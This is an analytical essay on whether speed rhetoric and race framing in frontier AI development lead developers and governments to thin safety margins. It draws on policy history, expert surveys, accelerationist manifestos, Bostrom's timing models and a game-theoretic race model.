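# How Praise of Speed Affects Safety in the Race to Build Frontier AI

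## What is claimed about speed and safety, and how to test it

In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, a QR code below the text led to a letter about China's progress and a five-point plan for winning. Critics claim that language like this, which prizes speed, leads people to accept smaller safety margins than they otherwise would.

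*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and also the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Speed rhetoric* is public or internal language that treats going faster as good in itself or as beyond question. It need not mention a rival. For example, *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, describes "accelerationists" who portray AI as a transformative force to be unleashed, and a person could hold that view even if there were only one AI company.

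The *race frame* describes a technology as a contest that one side wins and the others lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a very clear example, Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Speed rhetoric often uses the race frame, but the two are not the same, because one can also try to win a race by slowing a rival, as the Biden administration tried to do in 2022 when it restricted China's access to advanced chips.

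A *safety margin* is the testing time, physical safeguards, reserve capacity or authority to stop work that protects against an accident. In an AI company, it might be six weeks of testing before a release or one manager's power to cancel the release. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. It is tempting to cut a safety margin because on most days it has no visible effect.

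A *security dilemma* is a situation in which one state's defensive step looks like a threat to another, which then responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a fight. Rendall and his co-authors apply the idea to AI. They argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same programme and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Words probably matter more in such a contest than when each side can count the other's weapons.

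### Speed, competition and talk

Discussion of "the AI race" tends to conflate three separate things: how fast work goes, how strong the competition is, and how people talk about both. A team can hurry because its money runs out in June, even if it has no competitor. Two firms can compete hard over reliability and work more slowly as a result. Officials can also talk about a race while spending little on one, which is why *Artificial intelligence international competition and the balance of power* (2018) compares what the US military was saying about AI with what the United States was investing in it. Press rhetoric may also differ from elite opinion. *Mainframes*, a study of rhetorical frames by the Washington research centre CSET, begins with "arms race" headlines in *Wired* and *The Wall Street Journal* and examines how accurately they represent that opinion.

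The distinction matters in AI because the talk and the competition may concern different rivals. The talk is mostly about China. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the existing race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as capable people) is mainly between US companies. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is closer to the truth, a firm that skips a test and cites China may have skipped it because of a US competitor, in which case anyone who studied only the speeches would get the cause wrong.

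### The claim in four steps

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Speed rhetoric changes what people believe, either about a rival or about the cost of delay.
2. Those beliefs change decisions.
3. The decisions thin a safety margin.
4. The thinner margin raises the chance of an accident.

Each step in the chain can fail. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. The first step failed with at least one official, who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

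*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the US Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses tied the unfettered development of AI to American values, and how some senators then made the same connection. This is decent evidence that phrases spread from witnesses to legislators. It is weaker evidence that the witnesses changed what senators believed, since a senator who repeats a witness's line may have already held the view or merely found the line useful.

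Belief can also change decisions without affecting safety margins. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, amid warnings about China, but a larger budget does not by itself cause anyone to skip a test. A manager who wants a product sooner can hire more engineers or drop a feature instead of reducing the safety margin. Some checks are also redundant, so cutting them adds little risk.

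Most writing about AI races concerns the later steps, after competitors have started racing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that worsens every other category of AI risk, because competitors come under pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. Formal race models likewise start from competitors who already know or believe that they have rivals. Even if this work is entirely right that racers cut corners, it does not prove the first step, that talk of racing led them to race.

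### Cause, excuse or description

If a company's leaders talk constantly about winning and the company then drops a test, there are at least three ways to interpret the connection.

The *cause* reading is that talk of a race led the leaders to drop the test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) gave an early and clear version of this view, arguing that the real danger for each country is "that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to rush", rather than that it will fall behind. The *excuse* reading is that the leaders wanted to drop the test anyway, for money or out of impatience with regulation, and used the race as a presentable reason. The *description* reading is that the competition is real and does the damage, and people talk about a race because they are in one, in which case better language would change very little.

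Evidence that praise of speed causes safety cuts would be a change in talk that comes before a change in decisions, while competition stays the same. The clearest case would be one where people cut a safety margin although they had no rival, because they believed they had one or valued speed for its own sake. False beliefs can have real effects. Rendall and his co-authors note that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

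Documents are also useful evidence if they give speed as the reason for dropping a particular check, especially if they are private and date from the decision itself. The Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment, comes close to this. Public statements are weaker evidence, because the reason a speaker gives an audience for not adding a check may not be the speaker's own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects many such statements, including a line from a hearing that the way to beat China is to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

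The argument about competing with China looks more like an excuse when people use it to support every kind of proposal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that anything can get done once it has the word China on it. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, which has no obvious bearing on safety.

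People have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it to restrict chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. The Trump administration also described AI as a race but reversed much of Biden's policy. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that the revocation had been right, but R1 is unlikely to have prompted a decision made on the day it came out.

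This is suggestive but not conclusive. Trump's advisers could have feared China well before R1. The two administrations also disagreed about what winning means. For many of Biden's officials it meant reaching AGI first, while for David Sacks it means the world runs on American technology. People who sincerely believe in a race will want different policies if they define winning differently.

If a race continued after the rival proved absent, that counts against the description reading. If the people in charge knew that nobody was chasing them and carried on, something other than the rival was driving them, and the excuse reading (or plain momentum) looks better. If they didn't know, they were still acting on their belief in a rival, which supports the cause reading. The date on which each decision-maker found out is therefore more useful for telling these readings apart than the date on which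 the rival dropped out.

If the description reading is right, safety margins should depend on the competition, not on what anyone says about it. They should shrink as the gap between competitors closes and recover when one withdraws, and firms that never boast about speed should cut them as much as firms that do. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, gives a reason to expect this. It argues that technological arms races push governments to take risks that fall partly on other people, including the citizens of neutral countries, so a government has less reason to hold back. Its leading example is the atomic bomb, which the United States pursued partly from fear of a German one. This example fits the description reading poorly, because the Americans were acting on a belief about Germany.

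The readings can also be true together, because an excuse is useful only if an audience accepts it. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Whether or not the firm believed this, the cause reading is true of any voter or assembly member who opposed the bill because they believed it. So the question has to be asked about a particular person's decision, since it has no single answer for "the race narrative" in general.

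Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The security dilemma shows how this could happen, with one government announcing a race and another seeing a threat and starting to compete. From then on, both the description reading and the cause reading are correct, because talk of a race accurately describes a situation that it helped cause.

Much of the current case for the excuse reading comes from a small circle of people. Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder backed two of the research centres whose ideas appear to have shaped Biden's policy on China. The quotations and budget figures stand regardless of who collected them, but the claims about motive deserve more caution.

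### The 2018 paper on race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were the first to argue the claim about AI at any length, in the five-page paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They wrote it in November 2017, the same year that China's State Council published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

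They treated the race narrative and an actual race as two sources of danger, where most people had seen one. The dangers they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about these dangers, and how to describe the rush to build powerful AI in a way that encourages collaboration.

They made an argument about potential risks but did not measure whether anyone who heard race talk went on to cut corners, so the first step of the chain remained a plausible conjecture. They conceded a good deal to the description reading at the outset, writing that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", such as the contest among companies for a limited pool of talented researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more skeptical about the contest between states, saying that the story of a US–China race for dominance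 "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He still regards the companies' race as real.

### How experts rate competitive pressure

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about AI risks, including competition. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

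Experts rated "competitive dynamics" as tied for the most severe of 24 risks, alongside AI with dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, each with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. Their average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

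These numbers should be read with caution because experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and only 68 of the 272 claimed it for competitive dynamics. People who study races may well find them more alarming than others do, a possibility that Saeri and his colleagues raise about their specialists in general. When the whole panel picked their top three concerns, competition was not among the five most common choices.

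The definition the experts saw also includes the later steps of the chain. It describes developers or states competing in an AI "race" by moving rapidly, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The score therefore measures how much harm the panel expects from competition that reduces safety margins, and is not separate evidence that competition reduces them. The study did not cover rhetoric. One participant, who compared AI with the car and chemical industries, expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". In that account, market pressure is enough to cause such releases, even if nobody is persuaded by praise of speed.

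The panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7% when it assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by governments and organisations. This was one of the largest drops for any risk, but the study does not show whether the experts thought the problem was tractable or the estimate had further to fall because it started high. One participant suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it, but was less certain about what would work between states.

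## Four arguments for going fast

People who want AI to develop faster usually give one of four reasons: speed is good in itself, delay leads to deaths, a rival will get there first, or going fast is safer than waiting. People often mix these reasons, but each depends on different facts, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has made a careful case that delay leads to deaths, but he doesn't treat speed as good in itself.

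### Speed as a good in itself

The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti gave the purest version of this view. In *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (1909), he announced "a new beauty: the beauty of speed" and called a roaring car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, a famous Greek statue. The manifesto opens with Marinetti racing his car through the streets. He stops short to avoid two cyclists, rolls into a ditch and climbs out filthy and overjoyed. He also prizes danger. His first point promises to sing "the love of danger", and his ninth glorifies war. He went on to a lifelong association with Mussolini's Fascism.

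Few people who praise speed today claim to love danger. When Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's engineers to "move fast and break things", he was accepting some breakage so that they could learn quickly, which is sensible when someone can restore a broken web page in an hour. In 2014 he replaced the motto with "move fast with stable infrastructure", explaining that the time engineers spent fixing bugs had cancelled out the gain in speed.

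Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, describes capitalism and technology as a feedback loop in which profits pay for better machines and better machines bring more profit. In his theory, laws and moral scruples slow the loop. Land wants it to continue, even if it eventually discards human beings.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is related to Land's theory but more cheerful. According to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos launched it on Twitter in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist who runs the hardware start-up Extropic. In a talk quoted in DT Next's *The Automation Race*, Verdon said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He based his theory on thermodynamics. Living things and economies capture energy and use it to grow,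 so he holds that the universe tends towards growth and that markets are the best way people have found to grow.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these strands together in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which borrows directly from Marinetti. Marinetti had called for poetry to be "a violent attack on unknown forces", and Andreessen calls for technology to be "a violent assault" on them. He credits the line only to a manifesto of another time and place, but he lists Marinetti and Land among his "patron saints", as Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* reported. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, an essay on what he calls technofascism, Toscano (2026) cites Andreessen's "enthusiasm for the futurist fascism of Marinetti". That reads a lot into a borrowed sentence, since Marinetti wrote it ten years before he helped to write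 the Fascist manifesto. But Andreessen did adopt Marinetti's combative tone, and his manifesto has a section on "the enemy" that includes deceleration.

If speed were good in itself, it would be worth having even in a car heading for a wall, and hardly anyone believes that. Verdon and Andreessen also assume that markets and technology tend to produce good results if people leave them alone. Verdon presents this tendency as natural, but being natural does not justify it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if everything is part of nature, then so are altruists and regulators, and Verdon needs to explain why their efforts to slow development are unnatural.

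Accelerationists can drop the argument from physics and reply that nobody can predict the future well enough to direct it, so trial and error in a market will work better than any plan. This is a good reply for most products, but it assumes that people survive the errors and can correct them, which critics doubt for the most capable AI.

In *Speed and Politics* (1977), the French theorist Paul Virilio asked who gains from speed. He thought that armies and states rule by moving faster than other people can respond, which makes speed a form of power. His main modern example was nuclear missiles. As flight times fell to minutes, political leaders had less time to decide, and more of the decision passed to machines and standing procedures. He also liked to say that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck. Virilio gives examples but doesn't test his claims, and speed can also serve the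 weak, as when an ambulance arrives quickly. But his point about decision time applies to safety margins, because a manager with authority to stop a project can use it only if there is time to notice a problem and object.

By 2026 few people still used the e/acc label. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a LessWrong essay from that year, calls the movement "for the most part, dead" and attributes this to AI becoming so ordinary that enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart. The commenter who raised the point about regulators thought e/acc had faded because it got the unregulated technology industry it wanted.

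Some evidence supports the idea that the movement faded because it won. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible, was one of e/acc's chief opponents because many of its members worry about AI risk. In China, the professor Lu Zhoulai (2026) argued in *Technological Accelerationism Is Not the Answer to Capitalism's Future but the Problem Itself* that right-wing accelerationism had fully merged with American state power. Lu was contrasting American capitalism with China's state-led approach, so this is a critic's judgment.

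Andreessen has not backed away from his manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. But his political case had already shifted. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) base much of their argument on "American technology supremacy" and the start-ups they say it needs. That argument is more about beating other countries than about the beauty of speed.

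### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's manifesto also makes a moral claim that does not depend on Marinetti or physics. It says that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This is a reason to hurry only if AI would save many lives, faster development would save them sooner, and the lives saved would outweigh any added danger.

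One can set this out as a simple sum. A year's delay is worthwhile when

(cut in the risk of catastrophe) × (lives a catastrophe would take) > (lives lost to a year's delay)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year of delay costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of the world's yearly deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Six million divided by 8 billion is 0.00075. A year's delay therefore pays when it cuts the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. All the inputs in this table are illustrative too:

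| Assumption | Lives lost per year of delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 |
| AI saves fewer people | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125 |
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million | 8 billion | 0.78 |
| Catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 6 million | 800 million | 0.75 |
| Catastrophe also counts 72 billion future people | 6 million | 80 billion | 0.0075 |
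| Disaster kills a million people | 6 million | 1 million | Delay never pays |

Andreessen's argument is strongest for limited disasters. If the worst that AI could do were to kill a million people, a year's delay would do more harm than good by this estimate of its harm, even if it removed the danger completely. But if extinction is possible, a very small cut in that risk is enough to justify the delay.

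The same calculation works for longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, has proposed holding off superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, the twelve-year delay would mean 72 million more deaths in the starting case, and would have to cut the risk by more than 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent every death, that threshold rises to about 9.3 points.

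Concern for future people can outweigh every other consideration. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with what looks like the strongest possible case for haste. Our galactic supercluster has about 10 trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom then argues for putting safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concludes that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He says that a utilitarian who counts all possible people should make safety "priority number one, two, three and four".

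He acknowledged that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On that view, speed matters because people who die of old age before the technology arrives lose their chance at it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a version of that view that counts only people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is when *x*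 is below about 97%.

Of course, the real choice is not between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the risk over time, and the best time to wait before launching is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice under the model.

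With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives no wait if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. The wait is about eight months if it removes 10% a year, two and a half years if it removes 50%, and 15 months if it removes 90%. Waiting isn't worthwhile when safety work reduces the risk very slowly, and it doesn't need to last long when the work is very fast. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait, to about nine years if the risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of what remains each year.

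These results favour haste far more than the starting case does. At a 20% risk, waiting is better in Bostrom's model only if a year of safety work cuts the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, roughly 25 times the cut needed in the starting case. Most of the difference comes from assuming that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths. Some of it comes from simplifying the death rate to a constant 1 in 40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual total is about 62 million, so the model seems to overstate the harm of a short delay about threefold.

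Even so, Bostrom's models often favour moving quickly only until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to advance fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. A company that cited him to justify skipping its final tests would be cutting the time he thinks is most valuable.

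Conditions like this are easy to lose in a summary. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his account of Bostrom's paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". He added just below that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but Bostrom had written that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. I think the most serious problem is whose lives the arithmetic includes, rather than the arithmetic itself.

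Under the model, a 96% chance of killing everybody would be acceptable for a 4% chance of very long lives for the people now alive, because people not yet born are given no weight.

Bostrom's fuller models favor more caution because they allow for people valuing each extra year of life less than the one before, but the best delays in them are still mostly short. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. Governments rarely give much weight to people who might live in a million years, but even a modest weight changes the answer. Adding 72 billion future people, fewer than have lived so far, makes the cut in risk needed to justify a delay ten times smaller.

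The calculation also depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. A delay could even increase the risk if a less careful developer used the year to catch up.

### A rival who will not wait

The argument from rivalry is that a rival is trying to build the same technology and will get there first if we slow down. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage, and the rival's victory would be worse than ours, because the rival would misuse the technology or build it less carefully. We should therefore go faster, even at some extra risk.

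All of these premises have to hold, and our extra speed must not simply make the rival speed up as well. The size of each effect matters too. Suppose, again only for illustration, that we run a 10% risk of catastrophe if we hurry and a 6% risk if we take our time, while the rival runs a 15% risk whatever we do. If slowing down raises the rival's chance of getting there first from 30% to 60%, the total risk barely falls, from 11.5% to 11.4%. If it raises the rival's chance only to 40%, the total falls to 9.6%, and slowing down is clearly safer. So the argument holds only if the rival is close behind, and governments have misjudged how close their rivals were in the past.

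The main objection is that the rival can reason the same way. Both sides then hurry, neither gains much of a lead, and both face the added danger. Supporters of racing can reply that this doesn't make it wise for one side to stop alone. Each side may prefer that both slow down, yet do worse if it slows down alone, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. The reply is sound, but it is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can check as to keep racing. Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat by moving their work into secret programmes, so such an agreement depends heavily on how well each side can check the other.

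### Speed as the safer course

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI made the boldest of the four arguments, that the safest path was probably for AGI to arrive soon but improve gradually. On this view, speed and safety do not conflict. Its supporters give three quite different reasons.

One argument is that developers and society learn from early release. Users find faults that testers miss, and society gets used to weak systems before it has to deal with strong ones. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to be informative, and if developers act on what they learn. Critics object that a system might behave well while it is weak and become dangerous only once it can do serious harm, in which case years of mild failures would mislead developers. Altman's side can fairly answer that keeping a system in the laboratory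 does not remove that danger and gives fewer people a chance to spot it. That answer supports releasing systems in small steps, but it gives no reason to shorten the testing before each step.

Another argument is that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious later. A developer who is a year ahead can stop for eleven months at the critical moment and still be first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He also says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. He roughly estimates that the most productive stage of safety work lasts weeks to months after a capable system exists, and that the next most productive stage lasts around a year. A three-month lead might cover the first stage but would not cover much of the second.

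The leader also has to be willing to give up its lead. A company that had spent years telling its staff and investors that it must not lose to a rival would have to deliberately let that rival catch up. It could promise in advance to do so, but the pressure to break the promise would be greatest when the time came to keep it.

The last argument concerns *overhang*. If developers stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused capacity builds up, and AI may leap forward when training resumes. For example, if the computing power available for training quadrupled every year, a two-year pause would allow a sixteenfold jump in the computing power used. People would also miss the chance to learn from the systems in between. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

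Overhang is a reasonable worry about a long pause that ends all at once, but six weeks of testing before a release creates almost no overhang. A long pause would also probably slow the build-up of chips, because demand for AI pays for much of that build-up, and governments could lift the pause in stages. Altman had given the stock of computing power as a reason to move early, but in early 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip-making, which would add to that stock.

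A month after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agrees with Andreessen that delaying most technology does great harm, but treats AI as an exception that deserves special care. He proposes "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He cares more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall pace, and wants to speed up those that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, so that they are ready before the dangerous ones.

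Buterin's approach requires people to tell defensive technology from offensive technology in advance. That is easy for an air filter but hard for a general AI model, which can find software flaws for people who want to fix them or exploit them. The defences also have to be ready in time. Buterin can reply that a partial defence still helps, and that his approach requires much less central control than a ban. He seems to have doubted that it was enough alone, since in January 2025 he also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency.

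Verdon's disagreement with Buterin is more basic. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast episode that Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted in April 2026, they debated several questions, including whether anyone can steer AI progress at all. If nobody can, defensive acceleration fails, and so does every other plan to choose what gets developed first.

### Who has to prove what

A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The precautionary principle extends this rule to other possible dangers, and Andreessen attacks the principle by name in his manifesto. Suppose a test manager at an AI company asks for six more weeks before a release. If speed is good in itself, her delay is already a harm and she has to justify it, while nobody has to justify the release.

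The manager's colleagues may argue from lives lost to delay. In the starting case, a six-week delay means about 690,000 deaths, so the tests are worthwhile if they cut the risk of extinction by 0.009 percentage points. That sounds easy to achieve, but no test can measure a change that small. Whichever side has to prove its case about the benefit therefore loses the argument, even though the facts are the same.

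When a colleague brings up a rival, an employee who wants six weeks for safety tests has to show that the rival will not overtake the company in that time, but only the rival has the evidence. If a colleague thinks early release is safer, she has to answer the claim that the tests are themselves dangerous because they delay what the company would learn from users. She is also asking the company to miss a specific launch date without being able to say which accident the tests would prevent.

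## How belief in a rival reduces safety effort: models and an experiment

Economists and political scientists have modeled how a developer behaves when it believes a rival is close. Their models can show which beliefs praise of speed would have to change to make a developer take more risk, but they cannot prove that real companies behave this way.

### The precipice model

Much later work on AI races starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first, so in this model safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability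 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much less it values a rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The report leaves out higher values, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

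The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They might get there gradually, with each team reducing its precautions a little because the others have done so.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage *d*, and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety level just below *s* − *d*, and it then expects about *s* − *d*. It will therefore leave the leader alone if

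*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or total safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the top team.

*d*/*e* is also the optimistic answer. If the follower drops all precautions, the leader has to lower its safety level to *s* = *d* to stay ahead, and then neither gains by changing its level. But a follower that took no precautions would be certain to cause a disaster if it won by accident, so *d*/*e* is the more reasonable prediction.

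With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind, and it could not get more than 0.2 by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would expect 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
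|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The units are abstract, so the percentages are not forecasts. The important results are the direction and proportion of the effects. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety level, and doubling the enmity has the same effect.

### How talk could change the lead and the enmity

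Speed rhetoric can change both of these quantities without changing the technology. A speech warning that China is only months behind lowers the lead that Americans believe they have, and one warning that a Chinese victory would end freedom raises enmity.

The formula assumes that both teams know the true lead, but the leader may misjudge it. Suppose the lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 when 0.4 would have been enough to win, which adds 20 percentage points of risk for no benefit. If it instead believes its lead is 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the follower can win with any level below 0.6. A leader who dreads losing would rather underestimate its lead than overestimate it, which may help to explain why governments have so often overestimated their rivals.

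In a two-team race with known capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the follower's enmity, not the leader's own. The condition above describes the follower's choice, so the *e* in it is the follower's. The leader already wants to win, and the only limit on its caution is what the follower would do in response. The report gives every team the same enmity, which hides this. An American speech about the horror of a Chinese victory therefore makes a leading American team less careful only if it makes China more hostile or makes Americans believe that China is. The security dilemma suggests that both could happen.

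*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a separate model of races between states, also finds that much depends on the trailing state. When hostility is moderate or the trailing state is weak, that state deploys a dangerous technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know less. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety.

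Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of *ε*/*n*, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the added risk when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again capped at 1. Here a team's own enmity matters because the team weighs its dislike of losing against its own risk. Hostile rhetoric at home is therefore more dangerous than when capabilities are known.

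In a third version, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. The report's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the race is most dangerous when both have full knowledge. Teams that know nothing choose total safety, because the gap between them is probably too wide for a small cut in precautions to change the result. Once they learn the gap, a leader who is far ahead still does best with total safety, but one who is only just ahead cuts its precautions sharply. In this example, the lead is narrow enough to cause a cut in three out of four races.

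Knowing more about rivals does not always raise the risk. If *µ* and enmity are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% for two teams that know only their own capability and 67% for two that know everything. It is lowest, at 50%, for two that know nothing.

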